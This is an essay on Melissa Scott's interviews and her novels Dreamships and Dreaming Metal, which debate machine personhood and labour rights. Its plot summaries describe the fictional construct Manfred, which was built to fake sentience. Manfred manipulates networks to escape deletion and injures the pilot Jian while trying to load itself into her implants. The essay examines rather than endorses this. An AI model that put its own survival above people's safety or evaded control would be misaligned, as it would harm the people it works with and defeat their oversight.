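# Melissa Scott on writing artificial intelligences: her interviews and the novels they discuss

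## Melissa Scott and the surviving record of her views

Melissa Scott is an American writer of science fiction and fantasy, born in Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1960. Most of her thirty-odd novels have queer characters. Two of them, *Dreamships* (1992) and *Dreaming Metal* (1997), are about whether a computer program is a person and what follows if it is. She has discussed those two books only a few times, usually in interviews promoting newer work. Her views on machine minds have to be pieced together from limited evidence, so the interviewer, questions and date of each interview matter.

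Scott wrote her first novel, *The Game Beyond* (1984), the summer after college and sold it as a graduate student. In 1986 she won the John W. Campbell Award for best new writer in science fiction, since renamed the Astounding Award. According to the introduction to *Melissa Scott* (1999), an interview in the trade magazine *Locus*, she earned a history degree from Harvard in 1981 and a doctorate in comparative history from Brandeis University in 1992. *Dreamships* came out the same year as the doctorate, after eight earlier novels. Four of her books have won Lambda Literary Awards, which go to LGBT writing: *Trouble and Her Friends* (1994), *Shadow Man* (1995), *Point of Dreams* (2001), written with her partner Lisa A. Barnett, and *Death by Silver* (2013), written with Amy Griswold. *Dreamships* was a finalist.

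SF Encyclopedia's *Scott, Melissa*, last updated in March 2025, calls her relatively inactive since about 2000, which is partly right. She published no original science fiction novel under her name alone between *The Jazz* (2000) and *Finders* (2018), and for part of that time Barnett was ill with the breast cancer that killed her in 2006. But the entry's own checklist includes fantasies, collaborations and television tie-ins from those years, and several later novels: *Water Horse* (2021), *The Master of Samar* and *Fallen* (both 2023) and *Point of Hearts* (2025). A convention biography, Balticon's *Melissa Scott*, says she now owns Candlemark & Gleam, the small press that published *Finders*.

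Scott's dissertation, "The Victory of the Ancients," was about how early modern tacticians used Greek and Roman models of war to understand gunpowder weapons, especially the musket. In *Interview with Melissa Scott (FINDERS)* (Thornton 2019), she explained that the old models gave the tacticians a useful framework but also assumptions that did not fit. She brought this up when Thornton asked about one of her novels, and she has described her interest in new technology in the same terms ever since. She wants to know what people think a new thing is like, and where that comparison misleads them.

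*Dreamships* and *Dreaming Metal* both take place on Persephone, a planet so hot that its people live underground. Pilots there fly faster-than-light ships with the help of *constructs*, sophisticated programs that work with people on starships and elsewhere. Constructs are legally property, and in *Dreaming Metal* a stage magician acquires one that used to belong to a pilot. The characters reserve the term "true AI" for a program that is a conscious person. In a scene from the later novel, which StoryBundle's *Dreaming Metal by Melissa Scott* reprints, the narrator treats an ordinary construct as at best "a clever mimic" of a true AI.

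*Personhood* means being counted as someone with rights rather than as property. It is separate from ability, so a program could fly a ship superbly and still lack personhood, and a society can withhold part of it from human beings whose minds nobody doubts. Scott told the fan blogger Lauren (2016), in *Dreaming Metal Author, Melissa Scott*, that the theme running through all her work is "who gets to be considered a person?" The contrast between rights and property comes from a question Thornton asked, not from Scott's own wording.

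### The interviews, 1999 to about 2021

Locus published its interview in January 1999 and put an excerpt online. The excerpt is a monologue by Scott. She talks about how she found science fiction (she was reassigned as a library monitor after breaking her arm in seventh-grade gym class), about writing with Barnett, and about the book she was working on. She discusses machine minds for a few sentences, saying that *The Shapes of Their Hearts* (1998) brought in biological robots as well as artificial intelligence. She doesn't mention *Dreamships* or *Dreaming Metal*, although the second was less than two years old. The printed interview is longer and may well discuss them.

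The next interview appeared in the November 2005 issue of SpecFicWorld's online magazine *Simulacrum*, which survives in full. Lynne Jamneck, the magazine's editor, asked nothing about AI. Scott mentioned *Dreamships* while listing what had inspired particular stories. She traced parts of it to three sources, none of them about computers: a picture of Steve Coy, drummer in the 1980s band Dead or Alive; the video for Murray Head's "One Night in Bangkok"; and *Seeing Voices*, Oliver Sacks's book about deaf people and sign language. Sign language also influenced the later novel, where one of Persephone's bands has a sign dancer as its star.

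Jamneck also asked about trends in the genre, and Scott replied that writers had barely begun to explore how information technology might change what it means to be human. They came no closer than that to discussing machine minds. Scott also said that the best science fiction pushes contemporary issues to an extreme, and that it comments on present dangers more than it warns of future ones. She had told Locus much the same six years earlier, when she mentioned critics who complained that her futures were really about "now." These remarks are a reason to be careful about reading the constructs as a forecast of computing, though Scott did not apply the point to *Dreamships* herself.

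*Melissa Scott* is an undated interview on the blog of the Odyssey Writing Workshop, a summer writing course in New Hampshire where Scott has taught several times. Its position among the blog's posts places it between early April and July 2009. Scott discusses her craft, including how many drafts she writes, how she builds a world, and why short stories give her trouble, but she doesn't mention AI.

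The next interview, by Lauren, appeared seven years later, on 23 April 2016, on a blog called Let's Get Beyond Tolerance. The headline calls Scott the author of *Dreaming Metal*, a novel then nineteen years old. Her website gives 16 April 2016 as a publication date for the book, apparently that of a reissue, which would explain the headline. The five questions are about where to start with her books, her awards, tie-in writing and LGBT fiction. Scott mentions *Dreamships* only in a parenthesis, where she recommends it to readers who like hard science fiction. She describes a pilot's suspicion that a construct might be true AI and raises the possibility that such a construct might be entitled to rights that the pilot's human colleagues lack.

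Catherine Lundoff, a writer and editor who had included a story of Scott's in an anthology, interviewed her on 8 January 2018 for the online journal catherineldf (2018). The interview was prompted by *Finders*, a novel set long after a war among AIs. Lundoff said that in the short story the war came from, AIs fight each other and use humans as pawns. Scott explained how the story had grown into the novel's buried history, but did not describe the AIs. When Lundoff asked whether *Finders* was related to her earlier work, Scott named her 1980s space-opera trilogy and did not mention her two novels about AI.

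Scott's one substantial statement came a year later, in an email interview with Jonathan Thornton for The Fantasy Hive, a volunteer-run review site, published on 1 April 2019. Most of his nineteen questions were about individual books. In the one about the Persephone novels, he asked what makes science fiction a good way to explore the issues they raise. Scott answered that in one sentence, then spent four on AI rights in a world where some human beings have fewer rights than a machine might win. She chose that subject herself, which gives her answer some weight, but the published interview has no follow-up, and the next question is about LGBT representation in the genre.

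*Episode 14* of the podcast Intermultiversal Space (Jelley, 2020) is the longest conversation on the list. Gareth Jelley talked to Scott for 73 minutes and released the recording on 22 August 2020. In his notes, he mentions *Finders*, mortality and immortality, and some books she recommended. He doesn't mention AI, and there is no transcript with the notes, but the subject could easily have come up because *Finders* has AIs in it.

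The last interview, Odyssey Writing Workshop's *Guest Lecturer Melissa Scott*, is also for the writing course and also undated. Scott lectured there in the summer of 2021, according to Odyssey Writing Workshop's *Odyssey Podcast #148* (2022), and the biography printed with that lecture matches the one in the interview almost word for word, so the interview most likely dates from the first half of 2021. None of the questions is about machine minds, but Scott touches on the subject when advising writers on long careers. She said they need not join every trend, and gave as an example the singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will improve itself beyond human understanding. She found it a fascinating concept that "did nothing for me as a storyteller." That fits the two Persephone novels, where the programs in dispute fly ships and run stage shows.

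She also said in that interview that she cares more about story and character than about theme or message. She had described her own writing to Jamneck in 2005, and again in 2009, as too "pulled-back," meaning that readers had to infer her characters' feelings from hints. This makes it risky to use the novels to infer views she did not state in the interviews. Her characters hold strong and conflicting opinions about machine rights, and by her own account she does not step in to tell the reader which of them is right.

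### Lost blogs and other gaps

Scott kept blogs for years, and they are probably the largest gap in the surviving record of her views. At the end of the 2018 interview, Lundoff listed two addresses, a blog under Scott's own name and a LiveJournal account. A few years later, Black Gate's writer reported in *Vintage Treasures*, the magazine's column about old paperbacks, that every recent link to her blogs was dead. As far as he knew, she no longer had a website, and he asked readers to correct him.

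Melissa Scott's website has a page for her novel *Dreaming Metal* (Scott, 2016), with the usual jacket description and no comment from her. The site also has a blog section, and she posts on Bluesky, where recent subjects include a book launch, an ancient octopus in a Cretan museum and a cat. No post about the AI novels has come to light from her LiveJournal account, her old blog or her new one, but posts from at least one of them could still exist in an archive that nobody has searched for this purpose.

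Scott is not known to have written an essay about her AI characters. The closest thing is her note on "Firstborn, Lastborn," the short story about the AI war. Athena Andreadis, the anthology's editor, published the note on her blog, Astrogator's Logs, on 18 January 2017. In it, Scott discusses the story's deadline but not its AIs. Her mother was ill that spring, the idea came three weeks before submissions closed, and friends who read the draft at short notice persuaded her that it made sense.

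The note allows a small check on Scott's memory. In it, she sends the story off two days before the deadline, but a year later she told Lundoff that she thought it had gone in on the last possible day. The difference is minor, but this was a recent story, whereas her surviving comments on *Dreamships* begin thirteen years after the book came out, and the important one dates from twenty-seven years after. They are good evidence of what she thought in 2016 or 2019, but weaker evidence of what she had in mind while writing the book.

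Two other sources might add something. In 1997, the same year as *Dreaming Metal*, Scott published *Conceiving the Heavens*, a book on writing science fiction. She told Locus that it had let her sit back for four months and think about how and why she does things, so it is the likeliest place in print to find out how she built the constructs. The Odyssey Writing Workshop has also released recorded excerpts from lectures she gave in 2003 and 2006, besides the one from 2021. All three are about worldbuilding.

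### Two mistakes about the books

Sources disagree about whether *Burning Bright* (1993) belongs in a series with *Dreamships* and *Dreaming Metal*. The SF Encyclopedia lists it as the middle book of a "Dreamships sequence," and Thornton asked Scott about "the Dreamships trilogy." Locus called *Dreaming Metal* a "quasi-sequel" to *Dreamships* and listed *Burning Bright* separately, and Black Gate gives *Dreamships* a single sequel. The case for a pair is better. Scott's reply to Thornton names only *Dreamships* and *Dreaming Metal*, without commenting on the word "trilogy," and she told Jamneck that much of *Burning Bright* came from a calendar of Venice and the fireworks in her town. The subjects also differ, since the encyclopedia describes the planet in *Burning Bright* as dominated by an online role-playing game, while *Dreamships* involves a dispute over whether a ship's program has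 rights.

The other mistake is that Black Gate lists *The Fire in Fortitude* (2022) among Scott's latest novels. It is a ghost story by another Melissa Scott, who lives in Britain, and the SF Encyclopedia warns readers not to confuse the two.

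## Manfred and Celeste: the machine minds of Dreamships and Dreaming Metal

Near the end of *Dreamships*, an expert rules that a starship's construct, Manfred, only imitates a mind. In *Dreaming Metal*, set five years later, a stage magician works with a machine, Celeste, that may really have one. The argument against Manfred doesn't apply to Celeste, because a brilliant programmer designed Manfred, possibly as a fraud, while nobody set out to make Celeste.

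### Manfred

Reverdy Jian is a freelance pilot who works with two partners, Imre Vaughn and a man called Red. A rich woman, Meredalia Mitexi, hires the three to fly to a remote planet and bring back her brother Venya, a near-legendary designer of constructs. According to Kirkus Reviews' *Dreamships* (1992), Venya vanished soon after his employer, Kagami Ltd., suppressed his claim to have created a true AI. *Dreamships* (Scott, 2014), a page on Scott's website, repeats Kirkus's synopsis almost word for word, so its cautious statement that Manfred "might be sentient" comes from the magazine and doesn't show what Scott thinks.

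The ship is custom-built, and Manfred comes with it. In *Dreamships*, according to Publishers Weekly, a pilot steers through faster-than-light space using a virtual landscape of her own choosing. She and her construct work closely for hours at a time. A reader on Goodreads' *Dreamships* page recalls that Manfred also followed everybody around the ship and chatted like an ordinary human. Dani Zweig (1993), who reviewed the paperback on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, wrote that those who work with Manfred "can't honestly say that they aren't talking to a 'person'".

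*Book Review of Dreamships* (2005), by a University of Maryland reviewer who gave the novel one star out of four, has the fullest account of what happens next. Venya believes that Manfred is intelligent and Meredalia doesn't. Jian gradually comes to agree with Venya, while one of her crew thinks sentient AI is impossible. Meredalia has legal control of the ship and its construct, and she plans to sell Manfred to a large corporation, which would probably damage it beyond repair while adapting it to other ships. SF Reviews' *Dreamships* (2022) describes her plan differently, saying that she wants to sell Manfred only after her brother has cut it back so far that it can never become conscious. That precaution is hard to reconcile with a firm belief that Manfred is nothing to worry about.

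On the way home, Venya sabotages the ship so it can't leave faster-than-light flight, and later kills himself. The Maryland reviewer presumes he was trying to save Manfred from destruction. Jian and her crew get the ship back to Persephone anyway, and Jian makes a private copy of Manfred. One Goodreads reader complained that a ship like this should have carried many backups, and a clean one would have been useful later.

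On Persephone, Manfred becomes the test case for Dreampeace, the machine-rights movement, whose supporters riot against union workers who want human rights dealt with first. By now Manfred has begun to act for itself, manipulating the local network to get itself downloaded and given to Jian. After further manipulation and some mishaps, it ends up with the machine-rights campaigners. Jian still has her copy and can't decide what to do with it, so she takes it to Lyardin, another genius programmer.

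Lyardin finds that stopgap measures during the copying left the copy imperfect, but judges that enough of the program survives to analyse. She concludes that Manfred is not intelligent. Venya programmed it to act as though it were, to help the machine-rights movement. Meanwhile the authorities have cornered the original. In a last attempt to escape deletion, Manfred tries to load itself into Jian's implants, the hardware in her body that connects her to computers. The transfer fails and injures her so badly that she will need artificial eyes.

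### Lyardin's verdict

Lyardin had access to Manfred's code, which can show where its behaviour comes from. Jian could never learn this by talking to Manfred, because more conversation only produces more behaviour, and a good enough imitation behaves like the real thing. If Manfred seemed curious because Venya had written a routine to make it seem curious, Jian's conversations would stop being evidence of a mind, however many of them she had.

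Zweig may have been alluding to this without giving away the ending. Zweig wrote that a program that comes across as a person is intelligent by some definitions, but that those definitions have weaknesses the novel only hints at, though Scott clearly knew about them. One obvious weakness is that a programmer can set out to meet the definition, and Venya had a reason to. Both the Maryland reviewer and a reader on Goodreads doubted that people would fight over the rights of minds nobody had yet built, but the fraud depends on people doing so, because Dreampeace already existed and lacked a convincing case.

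The verdict combines a claim about Venya with a claim about Manfred, and the second doesn't strictly follow from the first. A programmer who set out to fake a mind might conceivably end up making one. Manfred's later behaviour doesn't settle the question. A being that wanted to live might well arrange its own escape and seize any hardware within reach, but so might a program that Venya wrote to act like such a being.

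The damage to the copy does not necessarily undermine Lyardin's conclusion. If she merely failed to find a mind, she proved very little, because the damage could have removed whatever made the original one. But faulty copying is unlikely to have added routines for faking intelligence, so if she found those, they probably came from Venya. Her conclusion about his purpose suggests that she found something of the kind, in which case the imperfect copy was good enough to support it.

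The lack of a second opinion, which the Maryland reviewer also raised, is harder to excuse. Lyardin tells the other characters what she has found, and they accept it without anyone checking her work, even though people have been rioting over the question. Venya, who could have disputed her reading of his code, is dead. SF Reviews made a related complaint that Jian jumps to a conclusion on "remarkably sparse evidence", but didn't specify which one.

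Five years later, the ruling has become common knowledge. In the scene from *Dreaming Metal* that StoryBundle reprints, the narrator remembers that Manfred "was proved to be just another construct". She is a conjurer, not a programmer, so she is presumably repeating what people on Persephone generally believe. Critics have described Manfred less consistently. SF Encyclopedia calls it "a sentience slaved to travel the stars," while Publishers Weekly's 1997 review of *Dreaming Metal* describes Jian as "nearly murdered by an AI" and Kirkus Reviews' review from the same year calls Manfred "near-intelligent" and "murderous." Both reviews imply an intent to kill, which Manfred did not have if Lyardin is right.

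The attack on Jian is also the best evidence of how Manfred weighs human lives. Manfred may have put its own survival above her safety, or it may not have known that the transfer would hurt her. The reviewers' accounts fit both explanations, and none of them quotes Manfred on the subject. The closest substitute is a comment under Black Gate's article on the novel, by a reader who was intrigued by Scott's treatment of the "AI wants to kill all humans" theme. The reader found it more plausible than the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a machine destroys humanity as a side effect of making paperclips, but didn't explain what Scott's treatment is. In the Maryland synopsis, Manfred harms one person while trying not to die, a much more ordinary motive than wanting to kill all humans or make paperclips. The novel may therefore say more about this theme than its reviewers report.

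Readers disagree about how well Scott handles the question of machine consciousness. Kirkus found her treatment of it "rare and refreshing" in 1992, and Zweig liked that she worked the philosophy into the story without letting it take over or offering pat answers. On Goodreads, one reader objected in 2016 that she raises the nature of AI but never addresses it, and another wrote in 2026 that she lacked the technical knowledge to say anything interesting. The Maryland reviewer thought the book made no point.

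Some of this disagreement is about which question she was supposed to answer. notstatschat's *The hard problem of AI and other stories* (2016), a short blog post, separates the philosophers' "hard problem of consciousness" from what the blogger calls the hard problem of AI, which is when a program counts as people. Lyardin answers flatly about one program, but she doesn't say what a program would need in order to count, or what anyone would owe it if it did. Scott took up those questions again in the sequel.

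### Celeste and the theatre

Celinde Fortune performs illusions at Tin Hau, one of Persephone's variety theatres, with a troupe of computer-controlled, humanlike automata. A reader on the Goodreads page for *Dreaming Metal* notes that Fortune was born a conjoined twin and that her act, in which she multiplies herself through machines, draws on this. Fortune wants a more powerful construct for the show, and Jian is selling one, a SHYmate 294, because it makes her uneasy.

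When Fortune links the SHYmate to her existing equipment, the combined system asks for a name and becomes Celeste. Celeste loves to play music and starts jamming with Fire/Work, the band of Fortune's cousin Fanning Jones. Then Realpeace, a movement that claims to speak for Persephone's contract workers and opposes machine rights, learns about Celeste and sets fire to the theatre. Celeste comes to the rescue and, with Fortune's blessing, joins the band.

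Accounts of how this mind came about differ somewhat. Kirkus says Fortune links a construct to her equipment, the Goodreads summary says she combines two computer chips, and Publishers Weekly says she creates a program. Athena Andreadis, in a curator's note for StoryBundle, suggests that Jian's construct may have become conscious by itself, which would explain why Jian wanted to be rid of it. Fortune doesn't intend to make a person in any of these versions. In a 2013 post titled *Dreaming Metal*, the blogger Randomalex identified one of the novel's main questions as whether a machine mind takes deliberate human effort or could develop by accident.

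Lyardin explained Manfred's apparent intelligence by saying that Venya had wanted people to believe in it. That explanation would not work for apparent intelligence that arose by accident, and nobody had planned to make people believe in Celeste's. A sceptic could instead argue that even an ordinary construct on Persephone can pass for a clever mimic, so connecting a very powerful one to more equipment might simply produce a better mimic.

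Liz Bourke, who reviewed the two novels together for Reactor, describes theatre as "the art of making people see something that isn't there". She says music makes people feel something that could be there but isn't quite tangible. She thought this made the characters' problem more poignant, because they have to work out whether the AI is real or they are seeing more than is there and, if it is real, what responsibilities they have to it.

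Fortune is an unusually good witness on the first point because she makes her living by getting audiences to see life in machines, and she knows how the trick works. When she comes to believe in Celeste, she has more professional reason for doubt than Jian had aboard the ship. But she isn't impartial; a Goodreads reader mentions that Fortune quickly grows fond of the possible AI and doesn't want to give it up to anyone.

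The name "Spelvin constructs," used for the constructs in these books, may also be a theatre joke. American playbills have traditionally used "George Spelvin" to hide an actor's identity, often because the actor is playing a second part. Scott isn't known to have explained the name or the setting. She has written for the stage, including a monologue that appeared in an off-off-Broadway production called *Elvis Dreams*, and the characters in *Dreaming Metal* swear by "Elvis Christ."

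This time no Lyardin settles whether the machine is conscious. The people around Celeste judge it by what it does, especially when Realpeace attacks. One Goodreads reader wrote that an act of Celeste's, apparently the rescue, defines the difference between artificial and human intelligence, and that the difference has to do with altruism and history. The rescue is no better as proof of consciousness than Manfred's attempt to escape, because a program could imitate either. But Celeste protected other people when it was in danger, whereas Manfred injured a friend to save itself, and that is a good reason to trust Celeste whether or not it is conscious.

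The ending also avoids a public ruling. According to another Goodreads reader, the characters make a choice and the discovery stays hidden, so the public on Persephone never argues over Celeste as it did over Manfred. Randomalex liked that the ending offered suggestions and "nothing completely definitive." Kirkus, which had praised the first novel's treatment of AI in 1992, found the sequel solid but long-winded, with "few new insights".

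In 2019 Scott told Thornton that both books were about "genuine AI, an obvious person". That description fits Celeste well enough, but not Manfred if Lyardin was right. Thornton didn't ask about the discrepancy. Scott may have been describing the problem that interested her, in which case we can learn little about either character from the phrase.

### Scott's working method

Scott has described her working method several times, but always for her fiction in general and long after she wrote these two novels. In the 2009 interview with the Odyssey Writing Workshop, she said she starts with an "ur-draft," usually two hundred pages or more of sketches and partial scenes. To find the story's emotional impact, she writes the scenes that made her want to tell it, skips exposition, and reminds herself that "you can cut it later." Then she begins a real first draft, and usually gets 130 to 150 pages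 in before something in the structure makes her start again.

If Scott worked this way in the 1990s, a scene like the one where Celeste asks for a name could have come before any explanation of how the machine worked, though this is a guess. She does want to know how things work in her worlds, and "what it feels like to use them," as she told the Odyssey Writing Workshop around 2021. *Dreamships* shows readers what it feels like to use Manfred, since they meet it through a pilot who has to fly with it.

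Scott's 1997 handbook for writers, *Conceiving the Heavens*, may discuss the machine minds in these novels, but no passage about either novel has been found. Risingshadow, an online book database, describes the handbook as a guide to turning ideas into workable stories, with an emphasis on good writing as well as good ideas.

Scott said in 2009 that it had taken her a long time to give each character a distinctive way of speaking, and around 2021 she still called individual voices her weakness. Writing novels based on the television series *Stargate Atlantis* helped, because she had to reproduce how the actors talked and noticed details such as one actor's sparing use of contractions.

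One Goodreads reader found the people in *Dreamships* so artificial that Manfred came to seem "the most real of the group." Two readers of *Dreaming Metal* had trouble telling its viewpoint characters apart, though Randomalex thought each had a distinct voice. Such flaws would be minor in most novels, but here the characters judge a machine largely by how it talks.

Scott's habit of leaving feelings to be inferred might explain the ending that annoyed the Maryland reviewer, who complained that Jian wakes up after Manfred's attack with no new feelings about AI. The reviewer considered whether Jian's artificial eyes were meant to suggest that humans are turning into AIs, and decided that this was a stretch. But five years later, Jian sells another construct that seems a little too clever.

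## AI rights in a world where some humans have none

In a five-sentence answer to Thornton in 2019, Scott argues that science fiction lets a writer set up the question of AI rights however she likes. Earlier writers had already asked whether a machine could deserve rights, and people now vaguely agree that it could. So Scott asked instead what to do with a machine that is plainly a person in a society that denies rights to some humans.

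Scott called science fiction "really the only kind of fiction" that can look at such an issue, because the writer is free to decide what the world is like and what has changed in it. No society in 1992 had to weigh the claims of thinking machines against those of its workers, so a realistic novelist had no such conflict to describe. Scott could invent a planet, Persephone, where that conflict existed and show who objected. Later in the interview she said that choices and their consequences, for whole societies as well as for individuals, interest her most as a writer.

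A writer with that much freedom can also decide the answer in advance by telling readers that the machine is conscious. Scott did this in the interview, where she stipulated a "genuine AI", but she did it much less in the novels.

Scott said that "quite a few stories" had dealt with AI rights, and that even earlier ones had dealt with the rights of apes genetically altered to be intelligent. She gave no titles, but Robert Heinlein's "Jerry Was a Man" (1947), in which a court decides that an altered ape counts as a man, fits her description of the ape stories. A well-known story about AI rights is "The Measure of a Man," a 1989 episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* in which the android Data is ruled not to be the property of Starfleet.

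In stories like these, the audience usually likes the ape or the android well before anyone argues over its rights, and hardly anyone sides with the owner. Scott was most likely talking about this body of fiction when she said she didn't think there was "a whole lot of debate left there." By 1992, a novel whose main point was that a machine can deserve rights would have told many science fiction readers something they already accepted.

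### The "vague consensus"

Scott then said that "we have a vague consensus" that beings past a certain threshold, "generally defined by intelligence," ought to count as people. She didn't say whether "we" meant science fiction readers or everybody. She added that people would go on furiously debating the details, the definitions and where the threshold lies. The consensus she described is therefore only that a threshold exists and that something other than a human being could cross it. Plenty of people would disagree even with that, because they think only humans can be persons.

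Intelligence is an odd, or at least disputed, choice of threshold. It ordinarily means the ability to learn, reason and solve problems, whereas sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A mouse can suffer, but as far as anyone knows an ordinary construct on Persephone doesn't, even though it can fly a starship. Martínez and Winter (2021), in *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence*, noted that moral philosophers have based moral consideration on the ability to feel pleasure and pain. They also cited a literature review in which sentience was among the criteria that authors most often used for AI.

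The two thresholds may serve different purposes. Someone could use feeling to decide whose suffering counts and intelligence to decide who gets a person's rights, just as most people think a mouse's pain matters without thinking the mouse is a person. But intelligence alone is an awkward standard for humans, because newborn babies would fail many tests of it and nobody thinks they are property.

Whether Manfred is intelligent depends on the definition. Its piloting and scheming would count as intelligence by most standards, yet Lyardin rules that it is not intelligent. She presumably thinks intelligence requires more than skill, perhaps someone there to have the thoughts. Science fiction writers often use "intelligent" and "sentient" loosely for any being that is someone, and Scott may have done the same in 2019. If so, her threshold has less to do with problem-solving than it first appears.

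The philosopher John Danaher defends "ethical behaviourism," one of the positions summarised in *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026). On this view, a robot that performs in the same way as a being with moral status should get comparable status, so Lyardin would not need to look at the code. Venya may have intended a fraud, but if Manfred's imitation was good enough, Manfred would still have a claim to moral status.

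Recent surveys point more to furious debate over AI rights than to consensus. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about an AI that they were confident could perceive and feel. Even then, civil and political rights such as voting and citizenship were among the measures both groups supported least, though strong majorities wanted to hold the AI accountable for its actions. The survey also asked which abilities require subjective experience. No listed ability, not even working as a judge or a therapist, seemed to a majority of the researchers to require it. In 2025, Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked a smaller, unrepresentative sample a broader question, whether AI will ever need protections like human rights. Of their 76 AI practitioners, 42% strongly disagreed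 and about a fifth agreed.

Several American states have passed laws that ignore thresholds. Tennessee enacted one in April 2026 under which, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, a "person" in the state's code does not include artificial intelligence, software or any type of machine. The House vote was 93 to 2. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837* (2025) includes corporations in the same definition, so legal personhood evidently doesn't depend on having a mind. Tony Rost, in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), traced such laws largely to a worry that companies will shift liability onto their software, and objected that none of them provides for a review as the science develops. These laws don't refute the 2019 remark about fiction, because a legislator could accept Scott's threshold, think that current AI falls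 short of it, and vote for the Tennessee law in good conscience. But the law would also exclude a machine that crossed the threshold later.

### Contract workers and constructs

Scott said that what "really interested" her was the problem of an AI that is obviously a person in a world where some human beings, "also unquestionably people," lack the rights the AI would get. She called this a source of "fascinating social tension" and of useful plot. The humans' lack of rights is as important to the problem as the AI's personhood, and it is what connects these two novels to the rest of her work.

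Scott's question "who gets to be considered a person?", which she described to Lauren in 2016 as her constant theme, links AI rights to human rights. She raised it right after saying that she writes all her books from a queer perspective and is always interested in class, race and ethnicity. The question is about recognition, so it leads a reader to ask who decides and what they gain by leaving someone out. That makes it more political than her 1999 question about where humanity ends. It also applies to books where the excluded are human. She told Thornton that in *The Kindly Ones* (1987) the punishment for most crimes is social "death", which means that a society there strips people of their standing while they are still alive.

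The humans without full rights on Persephone are the contract workers. Most of them come from another planet, Freya, and are not citizens. The novels call them "coolies," a word once used for low-paid and often indentured labourers from Asia, and now a slur.

Scott explains their quarrel with the machine-rights movement in the scene from *Dreaming Metal* that StoryBundle reprints. Fortune, the narrator, is in the theatre lobby when word comes that someone has shot Micki Tantai, a sign dancer and the public face of the band Hati. He was arriving at a benefit for a girl who had been beaten up a few days before. Fortune and the others try to work out who did it. One of them asks whether the gunman was wearing a sarang, and there is an awkward silence.

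Fortune recalls that five years earlier nobody wore the Freyan sarang any more, not even the oldest workers. After the riots over Manfred, politically active workers began wearing it again as a reminder of what the case had meant for them. If Manfred had been true AI and Dreampeace had won it full rights, the workers "would have had fewer rights than the constructs."

Lyardin ruled against Manfred, and no machine has won any rights. Among the political workers, though, it is "an article of faith" that Dreampeace would have succeeded, and they are as angry as if it had. Their anger has some basis, because they had watched their neighbours riot for the rights of a program while they themselves had no citizenship. They still felt that insult after the verdict removed the threat from Manfred.

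A smaller detail in the scene also shows how the workers live. Jaantje Dhao, a member of the band Fire/Work, comes from the third generation of a worker family. He has seen the news on a public display. Fortune likes him and takes care to pronounce his name properly, but she doesn't ask him about the text running with the news because she doubts he can read more than the standard symbols.

### Dreampeace, Realpeace and Micki Tantai

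Dreampeace wants full legal rights for true AI. None of its members speaks in the lobby scene, and Fortune has a low opinion of them. She counts Tantai among "the few sane voices" for machine rights but quickly adds that he never belonged to Dreampeace. No one mentions how the movement would treat the contract workers, or whether it has considered them.

Besides opposing machine rights, Realpeace opposes the current Provisional Government and wants a return to the homeworld. Its members disapprove of "fusion," the mixing of cultures in bands such as Hati. Scott's website describes the group as a workers' rights organisation, while Kirkus's review calls it a terrorist group. It could easily be both. In the lobby scene, nobody has yet claimed responsibility for the shooting. One woman insists that it can't have been Realpeace, though Publishers Weekly treats the killing as the group's work.

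Some of the people Realpeace claims to represent reject it. Niantai Li, one of Fire/Work's guitarists, came from Freya with her mother, a draftee, when she was two or three. She is the first to blame Realpeace for the shooting, and she does so bitterly. Fortune thinks this is because Realpeace claims to know what is best for people like Li and doesn't believe the music she plays is good for them.

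Tantai was one of the few contract workers who supported machine rights. He argued that the rights of machines and of workers were "two sides of the same coin," and disagreement over this helped to break up Hati after the riots. Fortune reports his conclusion without his reasons, but some are easy to supply. Persephone denies rights to constructs because they are property and to workers because most of them are foreign contract labour, without considering what sort of mind either has. A society that began to consider this would find it very hard to justify its treatment of the workers, because nobody doubts that they have minds.

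A worker could reasonably reply that the comparison is insulting, because it treats a human being's obvious claim to rights as if it needed proving like a program's doubtful one. The comparison is also politically risky, since anyone who had linked the two causes before Lyardin's verdict would have seen an apparent fraud discredit both.

Scott has not said that she agrees with Tantai. StoryBundle quotes Booklist's review as crediting her with linking machine rights to "the rights of any aggrieved minority." The novel also makes Tantai easy to sympathise with, since its narrator thinks he is sane and an assassin shoots him. But Scott told Thornton only that the situation produced tension, and she offered no way to resolve it.

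### What the workers stand to lose

Part of the trouble on Persephone is that people argue about several things at once. Whether Manfred is a person depends on what Manfred is like, not on how badly the planet treats its workers. Whose claim the government should deal with first is a separate question, and people who agree that both claims are good could still disagree about it. The union workers in *Dreamships* who wanted human rights settled first did not have to believe that Manfred was a fake.

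Rights for machines would not necessarily harm the workers. If Manfred had won its case, no worker would have lost a right that day. The workers would have ranked below the constructs, which is humiliating, but the government could fix that by making them citizens. Keeping Manfred as property would not improve the workers' position. To show that rights for machines harm the workers, Realpeace would need to identify some other harm.

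Protecting jobs is one possible reason to oppose AI rights. According to Publishers Weekly, Realpeace sees anything that resembles AI as a threat to the livelihood of the masses. That fear is understandable, but it is a better argument against using constructs than against freeing them. Owners can already make constructs work without pay because constructs are property. A construct with rights might refuse the work or want wages, and human workers could then compete with it more easily.

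Voting is a more serious worry. Programs can be copied, as Jian copied Manfred, so if every copy were a citizen, anyone who could make copies could make voters. The votes of workers who had just won the right to vote might then count for very little. But this is an argument about which rights to give a machine. Persephone could stop people from selling or deleting Manfred without giving each of its copies a vote.

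Scott's 2019 summary is simpler than her plots. If the AI is "an obvious person," only priority and harm are left to argue about. In the novels nobody can be sure whether an AI is a person, and a mistake either way would do harm. If Persephone had freed Manfred for merely imitating a person, it would have ranked its workers below a device. If it keeps a being like Celeste as property and she is conscious, it has enslaved someone. Scott's one-line description of *Dreamships* for Lauren, in which the pilot only "suspects" true AI, is closer to the book.

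Because it is uncertain whether the machine is a person, the workers have a better case for getting rights first than they would if it obviously were one, since no one needs an expert to establish that the workers are people. The same reasoning could also postpone a machine's claim for ever.

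## Living programs, biological robots and hostile AIs in the other novels

Legal rights matter much less in Scott's other novels about machines. In *Night Sky Mine* (1996), published a year before *Dreaming Metal*, programs are more like wildlife. People call them hammals, and Publishers Weekly's 1996 review describes them as running independently, eating each other, reproducing and mutating. Specialists called hypothecaries search the networks for useful ones, then neuter and edit them and put them to work.

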